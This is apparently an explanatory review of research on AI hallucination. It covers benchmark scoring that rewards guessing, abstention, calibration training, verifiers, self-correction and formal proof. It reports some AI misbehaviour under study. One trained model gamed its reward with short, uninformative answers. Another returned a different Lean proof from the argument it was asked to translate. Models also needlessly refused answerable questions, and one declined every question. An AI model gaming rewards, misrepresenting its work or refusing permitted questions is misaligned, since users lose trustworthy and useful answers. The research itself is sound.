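A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and decline when the penalty is 9. If a model's confidence is well calibrated and it answers only when it is more than 90% sure, it will be wrong on at most 10% of the questions it answers, though it may answer very few.

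Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 15% chance on each of another 50. If it answers everything, it gets 55 right and 45 wrong on average. If it says "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right is below 75%, it answers only the first 50. On average, it loses 7.5 right answers and avoids 42.5 wrong ones, leaving 2.5 errors.

Another model might have the same knowledge but be unable to tell which group a question belongs to. As far as it can judge, its chance of being right is 55% on every question, so at a penalty of 3 it should decline all of them. The two models are equally accurate when they answer everything, but only the first can abstain usefully.

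### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Under binary grading, a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. At least one possible response is correct, so at least one has some chance of scoring 1, while abstaining always scores 0.

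They also examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards, including GPQA, the software repair test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gave any credit for admitting ignorance, and it gave little. On its ten-point scale, a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair response with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. A model could therefore score higher by inventing something than by saying it didn't know.

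The survey covers leaderboards from mid-2025, and scoring has changed somewhat since then. Artificial Analysis, for example, now includes AA-Omniscience in its general index of ability.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but someone who ignored the confidence figures would still get a false answer to every question.

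Binary grading can favour a less reliable model, as a comparison of two of OpenAI's small reasoning models shows. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the plain questions and then with an added instruction to guess when unsure, because only correct answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
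| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5 mini but also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is above about 0.08. It also answers more questions correctly when both models guess, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from caution rather than from knowing less.

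GPT-5 mini was also good at choosing which questions to decline. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, and its right answers rose by only 6 percentage points. These extra guesses were therefore right about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without the instruction. But even without the instruction, it answered too readily for a penalty of 1, under which answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

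### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to use what they call open rubrics, which include the scoring rules in the question, rather than closed rubrics, which leave them out. They think a separate hallucination test will not change developers' incentives while the main tests still reward guessing.

Scoring rules can give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this into the penalty version. With *t* = 0.75, a right answer then scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3.

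To test the idea, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

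The next table shows the effect of this check when the questions stated no scoring rules. The shares of wrong and declined answers were calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1, so they could be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Declined, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
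| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of those from Claude, which already declined to answer many questions. It also removed correct answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

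At a penalty of 1, the check improves every model's score, and so does stating the penalty. The scores below are per 100 questions.

| Model | Neither | Check only | Stated penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

For Grok 4 and Claude, a sentence about the scoring helped about as much as the check, which requires two answers and a comparison. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the check helped more.

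With an open rubric, the procedure also raised accuracy by one or two points when the stated penalty was zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics give developers a consistent reason to adopt it. The gain is partly a result of the design, because at zero penalty they replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The experiment shows that a system can stop abstaining when the rules make abstention pointless, not that abstaining can improve accuracy. The instruction to guess was enough to raise Claude's accuracy from 37% to 46%.

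Higher penalties exposed the models' overconfidence. The models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they did not decline enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the instructions stated the penalty.

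SimpleQA may exaggerate the problem, because its designers selected questions that mislead models. A model with accurate confidence on ordinary questions could look overconfident on this set.

The consistency check can also miss errors, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Based on the first of the two tables, with the check and a penalty of 3, Gemini 3 Pro would score about +34, but Grok 4 and Claude would still score below zero.

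### Signals inside the model

Models often decline to answer when told to, so something inside them must distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones at least some of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) was active by default and led the model to say that it could not answer. Familiar names activated other features that suppressed this default, so the model answered. When the researchers artificially activated these other features, the model invented facts about a person it did not know.

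This suggests that hallucinations can arise when a model recognizes a name, which switches off its default refusal, but has not stored the fact the user wants, such as a scientist's date of birth.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask why a model answers even when it has internal signs that it shouldn't. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their test questions have no definite answer, and others come with text that lacks the necessary information.

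Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an abstention. A positive margin indicates that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another. The models had some information about which questions were unanswerable, but not enough to keep them from answering these.

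The margin is a sum of contributions from components in the model's layers, so the researchers could look for the components that mattered. They attached an adjustable gate to each one and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to close all the gates, and classed components whose gates stayed open as promoting answers. In a separate run they added pressure to open the gates, and classed components whose gates stayed closed as promoting abstention. The two groups together made up a median of about 5% of all components.

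The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. The margin moved towards answering through most of the model's layers, even on questions that the model eventually declined. It turned sharply towards abstention only in about the last fifth of the layers. When the model wrongly answered, this late correction was too weak.

When the researchers strengthened the correction, amplifying the abstention-promoting components by up to three times, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate the false answers.

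Dividing the components into two opposing groups is probably too simple. Removing the components that promote answering should make a model abstain more often, but it mostly had the opposite effect. Of the decisions examined, 31.7% switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these components evidently carry some of the information that a model needs in order to abstain.

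Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network to decide whether to answer, based on the contributions of the selected components. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30% to 25%, assuming the tests contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the other figures imply.

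The network also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not seen in training. But the study covers only questions that can't be answered, so it doesn't show how well the same signals would catch wrong answers to answerable ones, such as a wrong birthday.

### Training models to abstain

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for declining to answer, just as ordinary training on problems with checkable answers rewards it for guessing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 reasoning models with a "binary retrieval-augmented reward". For each response, a program retrieves relevant passages from web pages collected in advance. Another model compares the whole response with these passages and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if not.

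Saying "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. If this reward were the only training objective, a model could do no better than to decline every question. A second term in the objective prevents this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The easiest way to increase the reward with little change is to keep the answers that are probably right and replace the others. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative responses.

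The next table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on GPQA, where the model could choose "I don't know" instead of one of the listed answers. Some shares come from combining published figures.

| Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after | Right among attempted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 8% → 55% | 22% → 40% |
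| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 1% → 28% | 49% → 61% |

On PopQA, the model's correct answers fell by about 2 percentage points, while its wrong answers fell by 44. Its accuracy when it had to guess was practically unchanged (20.2% before and 20.6% after), so it had not lost knowledge. But most of the answers it still gave were wrong, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

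The same training made the model more selective in longer answers. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 factual claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Readers may never notice this kind of abstention, since the model leaves out doubtful details.

The checking model looked only for contradictions, so it would have passed a made-up claim that no retrieved page addressed. Chen and colleagues discarded training questions with fewer than three usable pages. This removed some of these cases, but it also meant that the model trained mainly on well-documented subjects.

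*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention *r*, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right was above (1 + *r*) / 2. The researchers trained Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model with about 2 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

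| Reward *r* | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before training and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. At the highest reward for abstention, it avoided about two thirds of its errors but lost more than a quarter of its correct answers.

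Granite's refusal to answer any question fits the incentives. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right, well below the 65% threshold. Unless it can tell which questions it is likely to get right, it earns more reward by declining them all than by answering. A reward for abstention can't by itself give a model this ability.

The benefit of training also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With "I don't know" among the options but no extra training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, a net score of 38. Training with the highest reward left the net score at 38. But with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the untrained model would score −17 and the trained one +17. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

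Rewarding abstention also fails if a model never abstains during training. On open-answer mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with *r* = −0.25, it still answered every problem, getting 66% right and 34% wrong.

Jha and colleagues got around this by first training the model on examples in which they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". This showed the model how to abstain, but because the replacements were random, it didn't teach the model which problems to abstain on. After reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5, the model declined 39% of the problems and its errors fell to 26%, but it got only 35% of the problems right. At a penalty of 1, it scored much worse than the model that never declined.

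### What abstention costs

The most obvious drawback of saying "I don't know" is that the model answers fewer questions. The hallucination rate does not measure this, as the tiny MiniCPM5-1B's 1% rate on AA-Omniscience shows, so users also need to know how many questions a model answers correctly.

Models that can say "I don't know" may also refuse questions they could have answered. Users can't easily detect these refusals, because "I don't know" looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or has misjudged what it knows. Going by their own margins, the models in the commit-abstain study would have declined about a third of the answerable questions. Training a model to be more cautious without improving its judgment adds to these refusals.

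The right confidence threshold also varies between uses. Someone solving a crossword can try a doubtful answer and discard it if it doesn't fit, so a model that declines at 40% confidence withholds a useful guess. A nurse checking a dose may need far more than 90% confidence. A model trained with one fixed penalty for wrong answers applies the same threshold in both situations.

Open rubrics let the same model adapt, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask real questions. The model then has to estimate how much harm an error would do, which is hard to test. Even errors about the same fact can differ in seriousness, as overstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. A company building a medical or legal tool could write a threshold into the tool's instructions, but in the SimpleQA experiment, stating a high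 threshold did not make the models cautious enough.

An unsure model also has options besides giving a specific answer or declining. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and may be all the user needs. A model can also say that it is guessing or ask for more context. But strict tests often give no credit for any of these responses.

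### Whether people want a system that declines

A common objection is that users will prefer a competitor that always has an answer, so a company that offers a cautious model will lose them. Some evidence supports the concern. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on another model's ratings of overall quality. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, because the rating model gave more weight to detail. If users judge answers in a similar way, training on their preferences could lead models to make up more claims.

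However, a model gave these ratings, not people who had later discovered that an answer was false. A reader who can't recognize an invented detail may prefer the longer answer at first, then change their mind after relying on it.

Greater caution also doesn't have to make answers less appealing. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares responses to everyday requests in place of human judges, the model that Chen and colleagues trained with their binary reward wrote shorter responses, but these were preferred almost exactly as often as before (59.3% of the time, compared with 59.4%). By contrast, when the reward was the share of supported claims, the length-corrected win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. The model had learned to make safe, general statements instead of informative ones. But few everyday requests depend on obscure facts, so AlpacaEval is a poor test of how people react to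 an outright "I don't know".

Vendors make different choices about how often a model should decline to answer, and there is evidently a market for both cautious models and ones that answer more often. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers more AA-Omniscience questions than its predecessor and gets more of them wrong, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious.

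The objection is strongest for casual questions, where a wrong answer does little harm and a refusal is annoying. It is weaker for a company that has to check or correct a model's output, since every invented answer adds to its work. An assistant with a search engine can also look something up when it is uncertain, so the user may get a sourced answer instead of a refusal.

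## How reasoning can check answers

A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure withholds some right answers. A verifier (anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer) can recover some of these while still stopping wrong ones. Checking works best when it is easier than producing the answer. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 7,663 can take more than twenty trial divisions, but checking 79 × 97 takes one multiplication. It also helps if the check doesn't depend on whatever produced the answer, because the two are then less likely to share a mistake.

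### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right. It also rejects 4 right answers.

If the verifier shares many of the model's misconceptions, it might accept 80% of the wrong answers. It then accepts 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so only 83% of the accepted answers are right, which is hardly better than with no check.

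The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, then

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before the check × *a* / *b*

In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1. The better verifier multiplies them by 4.75, which gives 19 to 1, and the other multiplies them by only 1.19. Adding a second verifier as good as the better one would raise the odds further, to about 90 to 1, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but it would add nothing if it made exactly the same mistakes.

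The share of accepted answers that are right also depends on how often the model is right before checking. On problems so hard that the model gets only 10% right, just 35% of the answers the better verifier accepts are right. To raise that to 99%, the verifier could accept only about one in every thousand wrong answers.

Real verifiers don't have fixed values of *a* and *b*. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested language models as verifiers and found that they recognized right answers more often on easier problems. Their success at rejecting wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty and depended mainly on which model wrote the answers, because stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. A verifier that works well on one model's answers may therefore do worse on its successor's.

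### Re-reading an answer

The simplest check is to show a model its own answer and ask for a revision. The model gets no new information, so the check is only as independent as its review is of its first answer.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tried this with five models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into each part of the formula. The table also includes multiple-choice versions of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam. Its figures are percentages of all questions.

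| Model and test | Right, before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 → 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0 → 42.8 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |

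Across the five models, re-reading removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku kept 23% of its right answers and got 12% of the other questions right on the second try, so its revision was not far from a fresh guess.

The procedures differed, which may explain part of the contrast. On SAT the model revised its answer directly, while on the other two tests it first had to write a critique. Asking a model for criticism may lead it to change a correct answer.

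Models also overlook mistakes because the mistakes are their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would correct it, but when the claim stood in its own reply, it might simply stop there. Tsui measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

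For 14 open models that were not trained to reason, the average gap was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. Tsui traces the gap to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical response contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Reasoning models wrote two other large collections, where the typical response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

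That suggests training on reasoning can teach a model to correct itself using knowledge it already has. But Tsui planted most of these errors. When the models saw their own mistakes presented as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge usually lacks the knowledge to spot it too. Adding "Wait" also didn't consistently improve results in Zhao and colleagues' factual tests.

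Even reasoning models seldom change their answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them on mathematics problems and found that more than 90% of their later reflections confirmed their first answer. Many first answers were right, so some of those confirmations were appropriate. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so much of the checking was done on the problems that needed it least.

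### Comparing several answers

Another method is to have a model answer a question several times and keep the most common answer. If three attempts are independent and each is right 80% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

If all three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question works well against arbitrary inventions, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. This is probably why so many wrong SimpleQA answers were removed in the test by Kalai and colleagues, where the model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. But comparison doesn't catch a popular misconception the model has learned, because the model will repeat it every time.

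Comparing answers from different models is a limited check because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but that answer was often outvoted. Giving weaker models the same vote as the best one also lowered the accuracy.

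*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar agreement on general tests. When two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than the one time in three expected by chance. The tendency was stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models become more accurate, they may therefore become worse at catching each other's remaining errors.

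In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters would reduce the squared error to about 85% of a single forecaster's, since (1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3 ≈ 0.85. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2, averaging would reduce the squared error to about 47%. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something unlikely happens. The comparison with people is also indirect, because their figures come from other studies.

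### Reasoning about confidence

A model can also use its chain of thought to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Ordinary reasoning training rewards correct answers, including lucky guesses, but does not reward accurate estimates.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. The model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It receives

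reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second part is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, *q* = *p*. The first part grows with *p*, so the model still gets the highest reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of almost zero if the model states 5% confidence, and −0.72 if it states 90%.

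Some penalties meant to make a model state its confidence honestly can also encourage wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model states its confidence accurately. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. After ordinary reasoning training, the model got 63.0% right, but its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and its confidence was off by 3 points. On mathematics problems, the average confidence error fell from 26 points to 10.

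A model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence scores don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the retrained model assigned higher confidence to the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This limits how much users gain by discarding low-confidence answers.

On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 40 points for the original model. Ordinary reasoning training widened it to 46, while training with the new reward reduced it to 21, which still left the stated confidence far from dependable. A separate classifier, trained only to judge the first model's answers, had an error of 24 points on the same sets but was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones (58%).

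*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model states while it is still reasoning. With either method, the same model produces the answer and the confidence, so a mistaken belief can distort both.

### Running code

Running a program can check an answer independently of what the model believes. For example, a model asked whether 7,919 is prime can write a short program that tries every divisor from 2 to 88. When the task is to write software, a developer can run the model's code on examples with known results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists program execution among the objective checks that developers use as rewards when they train reasoning models.

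Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. For example, a program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year gives the right result for 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2028, so it passes any test built from those years. But it is wrong about 2100, which is not a leap year. Running the tests doesn't depend on the model, but the expected results may. If a model wrote both the program and the tests, it might also list 2100 as a leap year in the tests, and the program would pass despite the mistake.

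### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case at once. Lean, the best-known tool for this, is a programming language in which a person or a model can write both a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. However, the keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a gap without proof, so anyone relying on a proof has to check that it contains no "sorry" and no added axioms.

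In the arithmetic above, *b* is then practically zero for the statement as written in Lean. A model can produce a thousand bad proofs of a hard theorem without harm, because Lean rejects them all. The weak point is *a*, since Lean also rejects a correct idea that nobody has worked out in full detail.

Amazon applies logical checking outside mathematics. In *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, Nihill interviews Byron Cook, who leads the group, and illustrates the approach with a simple deduction. Sharks are fish, and no fish live on land, so sharks don't live on land. A company could apply the same approach to its own rules, such as an airline's policy of refunding tickets cancelled at least 24 hours before departure. If a chatbot refused a refund to someone who cancelled 30 hours ahead, a program with the rule written in logic could detect the contradiction.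 Cook adds that such a system can produce a record of why a decision was right, which others can check independently.

He sees less use for it when a question is ambiguous, such as whether an idea in experimental physics is true. He also gives the example of the barber of Seville, who shaves exactly those men in town who don't shave themselves, and asks who shaves the barber. A logic program is still useful here because, although it can't name anyone, it can report that the description contradicts itself, so no such barber exists.

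### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

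Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three a day after releasing the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI revised another fourteen, in some cases to repair proofs.

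Few people had read the 722 manuscripts closely, so the three withdrawals can't be used to calculate an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one had a formal verification.

Nearly eight weeks after the release, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, the same share as in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs that Lean has not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve,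 which would help outsiders judge how often it succeeds.

An earlier trial shows how uncertain unformalized proofs can be. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts had commented, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct but no longer counted one it had been confident in. OpenAI had used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs. A second language model can help find gaps, but it may also accept the same faulty step.

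### What a proof leaves unchecked

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one a person had in mind. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a bank balance never falls below zero after a withdrawal, and represents the amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof of the claim even if the real bank lets customers overdraw.

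Even when the statement is right, the accepted proof may not be the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for all *x* ≥ −1

The false proof factored the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The model was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². Lean confirmed the theorem, but a reader could have wrongly concluded that it had confirmed the original argument.

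Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written proof and a Lean version. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

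These differences don't show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps still have to check it themselves.

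Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is even harder than the halting problem. Like the impossibility proofs about hallucination, this rules out a method that always works. An expert can still compare a particular translation with its source.

A valid derivation can also start from a false premise. The shark example assumes that no fish live on land, but mudskippers are fish that spend much of their time out of the water. A perfect logic program would wrongly conclude from this rule that mudskippers don't live on land.

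Finally, a derivation can't supply a fact about the world that its premises don't contain. A program can prove that someone born on 12 March 1950 was 30 on 1 June 1980, but the date of birth has to come from a record.

### Where reasoning ability buys reliability

Reasoning helps most with tasks whose requirements are explicit enough to check. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers to each type of problem in BBEH could be verified. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain from re-reading. Models gained little or nothing on film recommendations, which were rated hard to verify. Because the ratings came from models, the exact figure deserves some caution, but the pattern fits the difference between SAT and Humanity's Last Exam.

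Checking works best in mathematics with a carefully written formal statement, because a better reasoner finds more proofs while the checker rejects the bad ones. It works nearly as well for timetables, seating plans and other puzzles with definite rules, because a program can test a proposed solution against every rule. In software, checking helps to the extent that the tests cover the situations that matter. In all these cases, a more capable model can give the user more correct answers without giving more false ones, if the user relies only on answers that passed the check.

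Many practical tasks combine parts that reasoning can check with parts that depend on outside information. In a tax calculation, code can check the arithmetic and logic can check whether the rules were applied consistently, but the current tax rate has to come from a source and the income from the taxpayer. Strong reasoning reduces errors in the arithmetic and the application of the rules, but not in the tax rate or the income.

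Reasoning can't confirm an obscure date without a document. Medical prognoses and other forecasts are even harder to check, because no record exists until the outcome is known. Reasoning may improve a model's estimate, but anyone who has to act on it can check only the assumptions and how often similar estimates have proved right.

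## Whether visible reasoning is a ground for trust

Most people who ask an assistant a question have no proof checker. They see an answer, often with some reasoning, and have to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose one assistant gets 95 of 100 questions right, but all its answers look equally good, so its user accepts them all and acts on five false ones. Another assistant gets only 60 right, but its user can tell which ones, so it never misleads him. The first assistant is more reliable, but its user knows only how it does on average.

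Trust is warranted when people rely on a system where it is right and not where it is wrong. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) defines "appropriate reliance" similarly: people rely on their own judgment when the AI is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on models beyond what their capabilities warrant.

A person deciding whether to accept an answer is acting as a verifier, so the share of right answers they accept again matters relative to the share of wrong answers they accept. If an explanation raises both shares in the same proportion, people accept more answers, but the accepted answers are no more likely to be right.

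### The case for showing the steps

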